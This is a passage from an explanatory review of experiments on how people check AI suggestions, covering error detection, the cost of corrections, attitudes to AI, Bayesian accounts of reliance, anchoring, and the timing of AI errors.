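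### Which errors people caught

Participants caught 82 per cent of the errors that looked like typing mistakes by the AI, such as two swapped digits. They caught about 77 per cent of the errors in which the value came from the wrong cell and so belonged to another year or scope. But they caught only 31 per cent of the errors that broke the rules for what counts as a valid figure. These rules appeared at the bottom of every screen and required, for instance, that a figure cover the whole company and be an absolute amount, not a percentage.

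This gap of about 50 percentage points is far larger than any other difference in the experiment, and it probably has little to do with trust. A reviewer who looks at the right cell will notice a swapped digit, but she can study a table closely and still not realise that a figure leaves out half of the company's factories. Many of these misses are therefore not automation bias.

Participants had even more trouble with one correct suggestion, in a table from BlackBerry. To see that it was correct, they had to know that companies can calculate the emissions from their electricity in two ways, using either the average for the local grid or the particular contracts they have signed. Only 21 per cent judged the suggestion correctly. If this was one of the three correct suggestions among the scored tables, as it appears to have been, it alone added about 26 percentage points to the overcorrection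 rate. A high overcorrection rate in this experiment therefore reflects confusion about carbon accounting as much as distrust in AI.

### The cost of flagging an error

People who had to type the correct value flagged fewer suggestions. In the simple comparison, they accepted more of the wrong suggestions and flagged fewer of the right ones. Survey researchers know this pattern well, because respondents start to say "no" once they learn that a "yes" brings follow-up questions.

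In signal detection terms, typing mainly shifts the flagging threshold. For the participant at the top of the table, it moves c from −0.08 to 0.03, towards accepting. Her sensitivity, d', goes from 0.80 to 0.88, a rise small enough to be due to chance. These figures are rough because they combine tables of very different difficulty.

The evidence that undercorrection rose is weaker than the evidence that overcorrection fell. In the thesis regression, typing alone raises undercorrection only from 32 to 34 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The increase is larger, from 29 to 37 per cent, for people who could also win a bonus. Beck finds this hard to interpret, since a bonus for accuracy should have made people more willing to do the typing.

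Beck and colleagues attribute the result to effort, and laziness probably accounts for some of it. But to type a correction, participants also have to work out the right value. A participant who thinks 533 is wrong, rechecks it and gets 533 again will withdraw her objection, which would reduce overcorrection without any laziness. Another might suspect an error but accept the suggestion because she can't work out the right value.

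Where typing discourages people from flagging suggestions, they recommend that one group of workers judge the suggestions and another correct those that the first group flags. This would remove the incentive to accept suggestions, but it would also remove a useful check on mistaken flags if typing provided one.

In the preprint's simple comparison, people who had to type were slightly more accurate overall, at 68 per cent against 66 (p = 0.028), but Beck and colleagues found no change in the regression. The most likely reason is that the regression adjusts for time spent on the task. According to the thesis, people took longer when they had to type, and the quickest participants did worst, so the adjustment would remove any benefit that came from slowing down. Because people were randomly assigned to type or not, the simple comparison is the better guide to the total effect, but that effect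 is small. Given how much individual scores varied, a p-value of 0.028 corresponds to a difference of little more than one percentage point, which looks like two because of rounding.

On the preprint's figures, having to type made people miss more errors and raise fewer false alarms, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. In the abstract of the journal version, published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026, Beck and colleagues report that people who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions, but they make no claim about accuracy for this condition. A reader of the abstract could easily conclude that having to type made people worse reviewers.

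The effects cancelled out in a test where four of the seven suggestions were wrong. If the AI were right nine times in ten, the same requirement could raise accuracy noticeably while still letting more errors through.

### Giving a reason for every decision

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports a classroom experiment from September 2026 that tied effort to the decision in a different way and had a different result. Students on a data science course at a US university first wrote a short proposal for a data analysis. GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, then gave each of them eight suggestions for improving it. The researchers had instructed the model to make four suggestions sound and four flawed. One flawed suggestion cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, another recommended an irrelevant data source, a third misinterpreted possible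 results, and the fourth proposed a structure that did not suit the genre.

The main comparison randomly assigned 129 students either to accept or reject each suggestion, or to do so and write a brief reason for each decision. Students who gave no reasons accepted 65 per cent of the flawed suggestions, while those who gave reasons accepted 41 per cent, and acceptance was lower for all four kinds of flaw. Acceptance of sound suggestions did not fall. It was 81 per cent without reasons and 86 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

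These averages give a d' of about 0.5 without reasons and 1.3 with them. So students who wrote reasons were much better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, whereas typing corrections in the emissions experiment had mostly changed how readily people flagged. One plausible explanation is that accepting saved effort only in the emissions task, where it let reviewers avoid typing. The students had to write a reason whichever way they decided.

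Deciding on each suggestion separately did not help by itself. In a third group of 62 students, who could accept all eight suggestions at once, 32 per cent did so. Among the students who had to decide on each suggestion separately but did not have to give reasons, 31 per cent accepted all eight. Among those who also had to give reasons, 16 per cent did, although the difference between these last two groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068).

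It isn't clear that reasoning made the difference. Among students who did not accept every suggestion, those asked for reasons spent a median of 297 seconds deciding, compared with 121 seconds for those who were not. Being asked for reasons may also have led students to suspect that some suggestions were bad. Tao and colleagues point out that this suspicion should have made students reject good suggestions more often too, which did not happen. But they acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of justifying a decision from the effect of the extra time it takes.

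Many of the reasons students gave were thin, such as "it's reasonable" for a flawed suggestion. Of the students who rejected the fabricated theory, only 14 mentioned a factual problem with it, while 18 objected solely that it was irrelevant or contradicted their own argument. A student who rejects a fake reference because it contradicts her argument is scored as having detected the error, but she might accept the next fake reference if it supports her argument. Half of the suggestions were also flawed by design, so the acceptance rates don't show how often students would accept suggestions in ordinary use.

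### Money and time

The bonus made no meaningful difference to any measure in the emissions experiment. Participants flagged slightly more often when they could win it, but were no more accurate. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been doing their best on a hard task, or that the bonus was too small or seemed out of reach. It was worth only 7.5 pence, or about 4 per cent of the fee, to someone with an average chance of finishing in the top tenth. We can therefore infer little about reviewers who could lose a contract over a missed error.

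The total time people took had almost no correlation with their accuracy (r below 0.04), yet in the regression the quickest quarter did clearly worse than everyone else. Both findings can hold because the other three quarters were about equally accurate, and a correlation over the whole range can be weak when only the fastest people do worse. Predicted undercorrection falls from 32 per cent in the quickest quarter to 21 per cent in the next, a larger difference than the one associated with attitudes.

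However, participants weren't assigned to work quickly or slowly, so this isn't proof that slowing reviewers down would help. For those who had to type corrections, flagging an error took time, which would make slow participants look more vigilant than they were. Participants also spent no longer on wrong suggestions than on right ones (54 and 55 seconds on average).

### Attitudes to AI

Among participants who took the survey, the half with less favourable attitudes flagged more suggestions than the other half. They overcorrected more and undercorrected less, and were more accurate overall. This surprised the researchers because one would expect attitudes to matter mainly for subjective tasks, and checking whether a table contains a particular number is highly objective.

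In the thesis regression, moving the participant at the top of the table into the half that likes AI raises c from −0.08 to 0.06 and lowers d' from 0.80 to 0.68. These rough figures suggest that people who like AI need more doubt before they flag a suggestion and are somewhat worse than sceptics at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. That would fit with their checking less carefully, but a difference in skill would produce the same pattern.

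Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. Judged by the size of its coefficients, the thesis regression does not support this. Liking AI raises predicted undercorrection from a baseline of 32 per cent to 39. For participants who otherwise match the baseline, the prediction is 49 per cent if they are Black and 37 if they are White. The regression can't explain these racial gaps, which could reflect schooling, experience with such tables or other unmeasured differences between the groups. The later analysis divides attitudes into four groups instead of two, so the difference between its extremes may be larger. Even so, the claim that attitudes are the strongest predictor looks doubtful, and time spent and the type of error both mattered more.

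In a one-line summary, Beck and colleagues go further, saying that who reviews "matters more than how the AI performs". But the experiment varied the AI's performance only on the first three tables. On the seven that counted, everyone saw suggestions of the same quality. The experiment can therefore support only the much narrower claim that the reviewer matters more than the AI's early performance.

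A more basic problem is that the researchers measured attitudes rather than assigning them. People who distrust AI may differ in other ways, such as being more careful with numbers or more familiar with the mistakes chatbots make. Depending on how the survey worded its questions, people who tend to agree with whatever is put to them could also score as AI enthusiasts and then agree that the suggested value is correct, even if their opinion of AI had no effect on the second answer. The regression adjusts for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent, but not for carefulness, familiarity with chatbots' mistakes or a tendency to agree.

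The attitude scores also cover only the 1,230 people who returned after the survey, or 44 per cent of the sample. The others performed much like the returning participants who favoured AI. If they held the usual mixture of attitudes, their performance would probably fall halfway between that of the sceptics and the enthusiasts. The difference is small and could be due to chance, but people who return for a second study may also be more conscientious.

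An experiment on teachers comes closer to testing cause and effect. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark, randomly labelled as coming from an AI or a person. More than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' revised marks were 22 per cent further from the objective rating if they thought an AI had given it. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

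Since the work and the mark were the same under both labels, the teachers' ideas about AI must have caused the gap. This is good evidence that a belief about a source, held before any experience of its accuracy, can change how many errors remain after a review. Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the effect to the teachers' perception that the algorithm was capable and responsible. They measured these perceptions rather than assigning them, so this explanation is open to the same doubt as the emissions result. The results for lenient marks also show that belief in AI doesn't always lead to deference. The direction of the error mattered too, which a general attitude score would not have predicted.

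### Why the first three tables made so little difference

Beck and colleagues suggest two explanations for their null result. Participants may have started with beliefs about AI that were too strong for a few suggestions to change, or they may have worked thoroughly and judged each suggestion separately.

In their discussion, the researchers lean towards the second reading. Some participants wrote to say they found the task motivating, and many spent longer on each screen than expected. Accuracy also varied a great deal between tables, which would not have happened if people had clicked through without looking. These observations make it unlikely that most participants were careless. But participants may still have been influenced by their opinion of the AI, because a person can read each table and still give a trusted source the benefit of the doubt.

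The result on attitudes fits the first reading better. If people had judged each suggestion only on the table in front of them, their opinion of AI should not have mattered, unless it only swayed them in doubtful cases. Rabin and Schrag's model, which predicts lasting first impressions, can also produce a null result when people start with firm views. In the version described earlier, a reviewer who gives the AI a 50 per cent chance of being good drops to about 7 per cent after three wrong suggestions, while one who starts at 95 per cent drops only to 60 per cent. The second reviewer still thinks the AI is probably good, so she keeps misreading its errors in its favour, as she would have after three right suggestions.

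If people re-examine every suggestion, a longer run of good ones should also be harmless, at least until they tire. If participants instead already had firm beliefs about the AI, thirty good suggestions might sway them even though three did not, and the first few might sway people who had never used AI. Asking each participant after the third table to estimate the AI's reliability would have helped to decide between these two explanations.

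Some features of the design may also have weakened the first impression. Participants had just seen one right and one wrong example in the instructions, so the three opening tables were not quite their first contact with the AI. They also received no feedback on whether their answers were correct, so some may not have noticed that the AI had begun badly.

People can also put in less effort before they have seen the AI be right. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that participants in an online fact-checking experiment put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. Because this is a response to the current item, it could occur on the first item as easily as on the fiftieth. The emissions suggestions had no confidence scores, so participants could not use such scores to judge which tables were safe to skim.

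Finally, the software randomised the order of the last seven tables but did not record it. Beck and colleagues therefore could not check whether the opening suggestions had an effect at the fourth table that then wore off. Averaging the score over all seven tables would have diluted such an effect.

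## The view that leaning on a reliable adviser is not a bias

A reviewer who trusts an AI that is usually right will sometimes accept a wrong suggestion. On this view, her reliance is still sensible, because to avoid those misses she would have to check everything, which takes time, or distrust the AI, which would make her reject good suggestions too. People who hold this view accept that reviewers follow wrong suggestions and that early experience changes how much they trust an AI, but they don't think either fact shows faulty reasoning. They argue that a fair test compares the reviewer with a careful person who has the same information and the same limited time.

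### How far three suggestions should move an opinion

Suppose the reviewer starts out thinking that the AI is right 80 per cent of the time. How far three suggestions should move her depends on how firmly she believes this, and we can express firmness as a number of suggestions already seen. If her belief is worth ten observations, she reasons as if she had seen eight right suggestions and two wrong ones. New suggestions add to the count:

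Estimated accuracy = (earlier right + new right) ÷ (all earlier + all new)

Three right suggestions raise her estimate of the adviser's accuracy to 11 ÷ 13, or about 85 per cent, and three wrong ones lower it to 8 ÷ 13, or about 62 per cent. Bayes' rule gives these figures if her uncertainty follows a beta distribution, a standard curve for unknown proportions. A flat prior, which treats every level of accuracy as equally likely, is equivalent to having seen one right suggestion and one wrong one.

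| Belief at the start | After three right | After three wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| 80%, worth ten observations | 85% | 62% | 23 points |
| 80%, worth fifty observations | 81% | 75% | 6 points |

People with strong priors should therefore show a small first-impression effect, so the null result in the emissions experiment is unsurprising if most participants had strong priors.

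Wrong suggestions also change her estimate more than right ones do. In the middle row, three right suggestions raise it by 5 points, while three wrong ones lower it by 18, because she already expected most suggestions to be right. So she should become noticeably more careful after a bad start but only slightly less careful after a good one.

This argument's weakness is that it can explain a gap of 60 points as easily as one of 6. To test it, an experimenter has to ask people beforehand how accurate they expect the AI to be and how sure they are. Otherwise a defender can always choose a prior that fits the result.

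### When a check pays for itself

A change of opinion matters only if it changes what the reviewer does. Checking a suggestion is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the suggestion is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the cost of letting the error through, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose a missed error costs £20 to put right later and a check takes £1 worth of her time. We can set d at 0.8, because people in the emissions experiment caught about 80 per cent of misread cells and swapped digits. She should then check whenever p is above 1 ÷ (0.8 × 20), or about 6 per cent. With a prior worth ten observations, she puts p at 15 per cent after the good start and 38 per cent after the bad one. Both are well above the threshold, so she should check every suggestion, and an experimenter would find no first-impression effect on her behaviour.

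People caught only 31 per cent of errors that break the accounting rules, and for these errors the threshold rises to about 16 per cent. The good start now leaves her estimate just below the threshold and the bad start leaves it well above, so the same shift in opinion decides whether she checks. A reviewer whose prior is worth fifty observations would check in both cases. First impressions can therefore affect a sensible reviewer, but mainly when errors are hard to spot and she is still unsure how reliable the AI is.

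Under the rule, a reviewer can also be right to accept every suggestion, even though she then misses every error. If 2 per cent of the AI's suggestions are wrong, 1,000 suggestions contain about 20 errors. Checking them all costs £1,000 and catches 16 easy errors, which saves £320. If she accepts everything, her undercorrection rate is 100 per cent, but her employer is £680 better off than if she had checked every suggestion.

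This conclusion depends on how much harm a missed error does and how much effort a check takes. If a missed error could kill a patient, the reviewer should check almost everything. A reviewer who earns a fixed fee per table spends her own time on each check, while the client bears the harm from missed errors, so she may skip checks that the client would want. The rule also leaves out what she learns about the AI from each check, so even a reviewer with a very good AI should check a sample of its suggestions.

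### Anchoring as a way of saving time

The same trade-off may explain why people's estimates stay close to a number they have been shown. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, modelled estimation as a Markov chain, a series of small changes to a starting value in which each guess depends only on the one before it. If the chain runs long enough, the starting value stops mattering. Lieder and colleagues found that guesses can be reasonably accurate well before the end of this initial period, called burn-in. Somebody with limited time may therefore do best to stop early, with an estimate that still leans towards the starting value.

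In a simplified version, a person's first guess is 10 minutes off, each step of thought removes a fifth of the remaining error, and she loses 10 points for every minute of error. The first step saves her 20 points, the second 16 and the third about 13, so each step is worth less than the last. If the time a step takes is worth 5 points to her, she should stop after seven steps, when she is still about 2 minutes off. If it is worth 15 points, she should stop after two, when she is more than 6 minutes off. Her answer is biased in the statistical sense in both cases, but the time for another step would be worth more to her than the points it saved.

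This account predicts that people will adjust less when time is penalised more heavily, and more when errors are. *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2018) tested both predictions by asking people when a commuter's bus would leave. Participants saw the timetable and ten past departures, then made 20 predictions under each of four payment schemes, which combined a penalty of 0 or 30 points per second of thinking with a penalty of 0 or 10 points per unit of error. The first experiment (24 people after exclusions) supplied no anchor. In the second (43 people), participants first said whether the bus would leave before or after a given time, which served as the anchor. The table shows how far they adjusted, as a share of the distance from the anchor to the true departure time.

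| | Own starting point | Supplied anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Time free, errors free | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Time free, errors costly | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time costly, errors free | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Time costly, errors costly | 42.5% | 32.0% |

Both predictions held in both experiments. The levels are harder to interpret. The computer drew each departure time at random from a range of plausible ones, so even a perfect forecaster could not have matched it and would have seemed to adjust too little. The differences between the rows don't have this problem, because all four schemes posed the same kind of task. They show that people respond to costs in the right direction, but not that people stop adjusting at the best point.

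*Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* describes a related model that may connect two of the effects in this debate. In that model, people who stop thinking early stay close to their starting point, so they repeat their previous prediction if they started from it, or lean towards a number someone else gave them if they started from that.

In AI review, the resource-rational account applies most directly when a reviewer sees the AI's value and then has to produce her own. A reviewer who can only accept or reject the AI's value has no estimate to adjust, but she still has to decide how long to spend checking it.

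### An AI that was said to be 85 per cent accurate

Supporters and critics of the word "bias" disagree most clearly about two experiments in which people predicted whether students would pass a course. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether extra time helps people move away from an AI's wrong answer.

In the first experiment, 47 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, saw ten facts about each student, such as absences, past failures and the parents' education. In each of 15 practice cases, they made their own prediction and then saw the correct answer and the AI's prediction. The researchers told them that the AI was 85 per cent accurate and chose practice cases to match that figure, but its real accuracy on new students was 66.5 per cent.

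The test had 36 cases and showed the AI's prediction from the start. The researchers reversed the AI's correct prediction in eight cases of medium difficulty, to create errors that participants knew enough to catch. This lowered the AI's accuracy in the test to 58.3 per cent. Each participant completed four blocks, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case, in random order.

Participants rejected 48 per cent of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25. The estimated increase was about one percentage point per second, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8. In the other cases, they disagreed with the AI only about 10 per cent of the time, however long they had.

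The second experiment had 479 participants, some of whom worked without AI. The researchers withheld three useful facts from the AI, including how many hours the student studied, so that participants had information it lacked. The AI again appeared 85 per cent accurate in the practice cases, but it was right on only 60 per cent of the 40 test cases. Some groups had a fixed or random time limit. Others had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high, and one of these groups also saw the words "low" or "high".

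| Group | All cases | AI wrong with low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, about 18 seconds | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, time set by its confidence | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| AI, time set by its confidence, with label | 61.9% | 43.8% |

The right-hand column shows substantial harm. In low-confidence cases, people in the fourth row had the same 25 seconds as those without AI, but did 24 points worse when the AI was wrong. Rastogi and colleagues attribute this to anchoring bias. However, overall accuracy was nearly the same in every group.

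### Whether following that AI was a mistake

Collins objects that participants had good reason to follow the AI, because the researchers had told them it was 85 per cent accurate and the practice cases had confirmed this. Collins treats the stated accuracy as a reasonable prior for participants to hold, and is reluctant to call behaviour biased when it rests on information designed to deceive.

People without AI were right about 62 per cent of the time. Suppose a participant of this ability leans towards "pass", but an AI she believes to be 85 per cent accurate predicts "fail". If the two err independently, the odds that the AI is right are (0.85 ÷ 0.15) × (0.38 ÷ 0.62), or about 3.5 to 1, so she should follow it unless she is unusually sure about this student. This conclusion depends almost entirely on the accuracy figure the researchers gave her. If she knew the AI was only 60 per cent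 accurate, the odds would be slightly below even, and she could reasonably keep her own answer.

Collins also points out that following the AI helped when it was right. We can estimate the size of this benefit from the published averages. People without AI were right in about 70 per cent of the cases that the AI got right, and about 50 per cent of those that it got wrong. The group with a fixed 18 seconds was probably right in between 80 and 87 per cent of the cases that the AI got right. Because the AI was about as accurate as the participants, the gains and losses from following it cancelled out.

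If the AI had really been right 85 per cent of the time and people had followed it at the same rates, their accuracy would have been around 75 per cent, higher than the 67 per cent for people working alone but still lower than the AI's. Collins therefore thinks people more often rely on AI too little than too much, citing a meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues in which human-AI teams usually did worse than the better partner alone.

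Another objection is that the experiments can't show whether people anchored on the AI's answer, meaning they started from it and adjusted away, or deferred to the AI unless they saw a clear reason not to. Both would lead to the same answers, and the experiments recorded only whether people agreed with the AI.

### What the researchers could reply

Rastogi and colleagues have a definition of bias that doesn't depend on whether following the AI turned out well. They model a decision as a product of three sources of evidence, which we can write as

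Final odds = (odds from the case)^α × (odds from the AI's answer)^β × (prior odds)^γ

A rational person gives each source its proper weight, so all three exponents are 1. Anchoring bias means β is greater than 1, so the person gives the AI's answer more weight than their own beliefs about the AI justify.

However, the experiments don't measure β. Agreement with the AI rises with β, but it also rises when people believe the AI is more accurate. A participant who believes the AI is 85 per cent accurate and weighs its answer correctly behaves exactly like one who believes it is 60 per cent accurate and gives its answer more than four times the proper weight. Researchers can't distinguish these two participants without knowing how accurate each believed the AI to be.

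The time result doesn't settle this either. A participant with 25 seconds can gather more evidence about the student, so she should disagree with the AI more often even if β is 1. Likewise, participants who saw that the AI's confidence was "low" had a good reason to rely on it less.

The researchers' best reply is the practical point that an AI's accuracy often drops when it is used on people or cases unlike those it was trained on, so a reviewer may well be given an accuracy figure that is too high. That reviewer then misses errors she could have caught alone, whether or not we call the reason a bias. The participants also had information that the AI lacked, but they used it too little to do clearly better than either the AI or the unaided group.

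Collins is right to object to the word "bias", because the results of these experiments can be explained without assuming one, though, as the researchers say, relying on the AI did damage when it was wrong. The explanation affects the remedy. If people reason well from a false figure, an employer should give them a true one, and training them to resist anchors could make them reject good advice.

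### Whether people learn from the errors they see

If people's reliance on an AI is reasonable, it should fall when they see the AI fail. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 US adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written instructions. Depending on the group, it failed at one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

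Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. The computer drew a random price, and they bought the attempt only if their bid was at least that high, so their best strategy was to bid what the attempt was worth to them. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five, and both differences were statistically significant.

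So people did learn, but less than they might have. If they had taken the tool's record at face value and ignored risk, they would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25, a drop of 20 cents compared with the actual drop of 6 cents. In terms of the earlier example, the bids fit somebody who began by expecting the tool to succeed about 40 per cent of the time and gave that expectation as much weight as a little over twenty observations. This comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions in the second part, so low bids may reflect doubts about themselves, and a dislike of risk would also have lowered the bids.

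Failures on easy diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than failures on hard ones ($0.23 against $0.25, p = 0.161). In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI reacted more strongly. After seeing five failures on easy diagrams, they bid 9 cents less than people who followed AI closely and who saw the same failures. This is consistent with their having weaker priors, but Anthis and colleagues did not measure how firm anyone's beliefs were.

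*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports a July 2026 experiment on how people revise a judgement about the item itself. "DGP" stands for data-generating process, which here means how the AI arrives at its advice. In the experiment, 377 people saw 160 photographs of faces and, for each one, gave the probability that the person was over 21. They then saw whether the AI rated "over" or "under" more likely, and could change their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of answers from before and after the advice.

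Beliefs did not change in 78.6 per cent of the pairs. Much of this was harmless, since people rarely changed their belief when the AI's advice matched it. But they also moved too little when they were unsure. Those who leaned slightly against the advice shifted by about 8 percentage points on average. By Bayes' rule, someone who put the chance of "over" at 45 per cent should have moved to about 69 per cent when the AI's advice was "over", assuming that the AI's errors were independent of theirs. Participants were right 61.8 per cent of the time before the advice and 66.2 per cent after it, while the AI was right 76.3 per cent of the time.

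Kovach and colleagues fitted a model much like the one Rastogi and colleagues use to define anchoring. They estimated an exponent of 0.51 on the AI's advice, whereas anchoring bias would require one above 1, and an exponent of 0.78 on people's own first judgement. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) had already found that radiologists also give AI predictions too little weight.

However, people who were nearly certain moved a great deal when the AI contradicted them. Those who had put the chance of "over 21" at 10 per cent or less started at an average of 2.5 per cent and ended at 31.8, whereas Bayes' rule would take someone at 2.5 per cent only to about 7. Perhaps they realised that they had been overconfident. A simpler rule fits the averages much better than the Bayesian model. Under that rule, people keep their belief if it is already on the AI's side of 50 per cent, and otherwise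 move a little over halfway towards 50.

That rule ignores how accurate the AI is, which counts against the view that people rely on AI sensibly. Half of the participants learned that the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time, and the other half got no information about its accuracy. The two groups revised their beliefs in much the same way. But they also ended up with similar beliefs about the AI's accuracy, which the informed group put at 68 per cent on average and the other group at 67. People who thought the AI was more accurate did give its advice more weight, as they should.

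Kovach and colleagues also tested whether participants reacted to apparent mistakes by the AI. They picked out cases where a participant was almost certain, the AI disagreed, and the participant barely moved. On the next face, people changed their answer 10.7 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent otherwise. Most of this gap reflects differences between people, because those who seldom change their minds produce more such cases. After controlling for this and for the current judgement, the drop was under one percentage point and could be due to chance. But participants never learned the correct ages, so they couldn't be sure the AI was wrong.

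### Telling reasonable reliance from bias

*Weighting Bayesian information in human judgment under uncertainty* treats anchoring and confirmation bias as Bayesian updating that gives too much weight to initial beliefs. On that definition, a person with a strong prior is biased only if she gives it more weight than Bayes' rule would. To measure the excess, an experimenter needs to record each person's own answer before the AI's suggestion appears, how sure she is of it, and how accurate she thinks the AI is at that moment. Bayes' rule then gives how much reliance on the AI her beliefs justify. Kovach and colleagues recorded people's own answers and confidence for every face but asked about the AI's accuracy only at the end.

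Another approach is to honestly announce that the AI has become less accurate, or to raise the penalty for missing an error. A sensible reviewer will then check more. An experimenter can also change something irrelevant, such as the number on the wheel of fortune in the 1974 experiment. Any shift in people's answers towards that number was a bias in judgement, even if resisting it would have taken more effort than it was worth.

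Skitka's flight simulator experiment comes closest to showing bias by such a test. The students thought the aid was wrong nearly one time in five, and a glance at a gauge would have exposed each error. Under the rule for checking, they should nearly always have looked, yet they followed most of the wrong instructions. Anyone defending their reasoning would have to argue that even a glance took too much attention while they were tracking a target with a joystick, or that errors in a simulator had no consequences for them.

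A good start biases reviewers if it makes them check the AI's suggestions less than their own opinion of the AI justifies. Suppose that, after the opening suggestions, reviewers who saw a good start estimate the AI's accuracy at 85 per cent, and those who saw a bad start estimate it at 62 per cent. If checking takes little effort and a missed error does serious harm, both groups should go on checking everything. If the group with the good start still misses more errors, sensible reliance can't explain the difference.

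## Whether it matters when the AI's errors come

Suppose an AI makes four mistakes in a day's work. If good early suggestions lower a reviewer's guard, she will miss more of those mistakes when they come in the afternoon than when they come first thing. If she judges each suggestion afresh, the timing should make no difference. If she trusts the AI only as far as its record justifies, an early mistake should make her warier for a while, but by evening she should hold the same opinion of the AI whatever order the mistakes came in. (The exception is a reviewer who suspects that the AI has changed during the day, who should give the recent suggestions more weight.)

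Several experiments have varied when an AI made its errors. In some, early errors lowered people's opinion of the AI more, in others late errors did, and in others the timing hardly mattered. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things at different moments.

### Trust, advice-following and error detection

An experimenter can ask people how much they trust the AI, observe how often they take its advice, or count how many of its errors they catch. Any one of these measures can change without the others changing. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites recent reviews which argue that researchers still have no agreed way to measure appropriate reliance over repeated interactions.

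The Berlin University Alliance describes a student experiment in which people trusted an AI significantly more if its error came early than if it came late, but the timing made no significant difference to how closely they followed its recommendations. Researchers at PNNL (2025), a US national laboratory, had people rate a language model's answers to trivia questions. After an error, people's trust in the model dropped at once, then recovered far more slowly than their ratings of how reliable each answer was. Some said they still distrusted the model even though its later answers were accurate.

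Trust is still relevant to catching errors. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, gave people 30 problems each. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer, made a final decision, learned the correct answer and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When doctors had first disagreed with the AI, they switched to its wrong diagnosis 26 per cent of the time if their trust was high and 8 per cent if it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent otherwise.

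Srinivasan and Thomason did not assign anyone to high or low trust, and this analysis pools the cases of all the doctors, so it cannot show that a good start that raised doctors' trust would triple their misses. A doctor who is weak at diagnosis has good reason to trust the AI and will also accept more of its errors, whether or not it started well. The analysis also does not show how much the timing of errors can change trust.

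How often reviewers follow the AI's advice is a closer measure of error detection, but a reviewer who follows it less often may be rejecting wrong suggestions, right ones or both. Experimenters have to count the two separately to tell which.

### One early error or one late one

*When Algorithms Err* (Kim, Yang and Zhang, 2023) reports two experiments on how people respond to a substantial error by a predictive algorithm. The error came either when they had just started using the algorithm or after they had used it for a long time. An early error made people rely on the algorithm much less, and the reduction lasted, while a late error had a smaller effect that soon passed. This is a primacy effect, but the timing of the error made no significant difference when people had more control over what to do with the algorithm's predictions.

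In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) asked 208 people to evaluate 14 legal cases, each before and after seeing an algorithm's advice. Self-reported trust fell after both early and late errors but soon recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered. Both studies found that early errors reduce reliance more than late ones, but their results differ on how long the reduction lasts.

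Kahr and colleagues suggest that people build up trust while a system performs well, which makes them more tolerant of an occasional error. A sensible reviewer would show the same tolerance, so it does not necessarily mean that people have become less vigilant. The reviewer in the earlier example starts with an estimate of 80 per cent, which is worth ten observations. If the AI gets its first case right and its second wrong, the error lowers her estimate from 82 to 75 per cent. If it makes its first error on the thirteenth case, her estimate falls only from 91 to 87 per cent. After thirteen cases with one error, her estimate is 87 per cent regardless of when the error came.

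A stronger reaction to an early error is therefore not evidence of bias. A difference that persisted after people had seen the same record of the algorithm's performance would be better evidence. The lasting effect that Kim and colleagues found may be such a difference, but we would need to know what people believed about the algorithm before they used it to be sure.

Even if this kind of primacy effect is real, it only partly supports the view that good starts are dangerous. It means that people rely on an AI less after seeing it fail early, which could lead them to catch more of its later errors or just to reject more of its good advice.

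### Why late errors sometimes look worse

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, found an effect in the opposite direction. They asked 364 people to imagine that they were military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children. Each participant saw 14 images that an AI had classified. Most saw the AI make exactly one mistake, and the rest saw none. The mistake was always to flag something harmless as dangerous. It was either severe or mild, and it came first, last or at a random point.

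At the end, everyone rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5. The average was 3.11 when the mistake came first and 3.01 when it came last. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, among people who saw a severe mistake on the last image, while those who saw a mild one there averaged 3.35. Freel and colleagues attributed this to recency bias.

The evidence that timing mattered is weaker than the main test (p < 0.001) suggests, because that test includes people who saw no mistake and so partly measures the difference between one error and none. Without them, the p-value for timing is 0.047, and the interaction between timing and severity is no longer significant (p = 0.08). The significant differences between particular groups were all in the military setting, and none of those reported compares a severe early mistake with a severe late one. Each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people.

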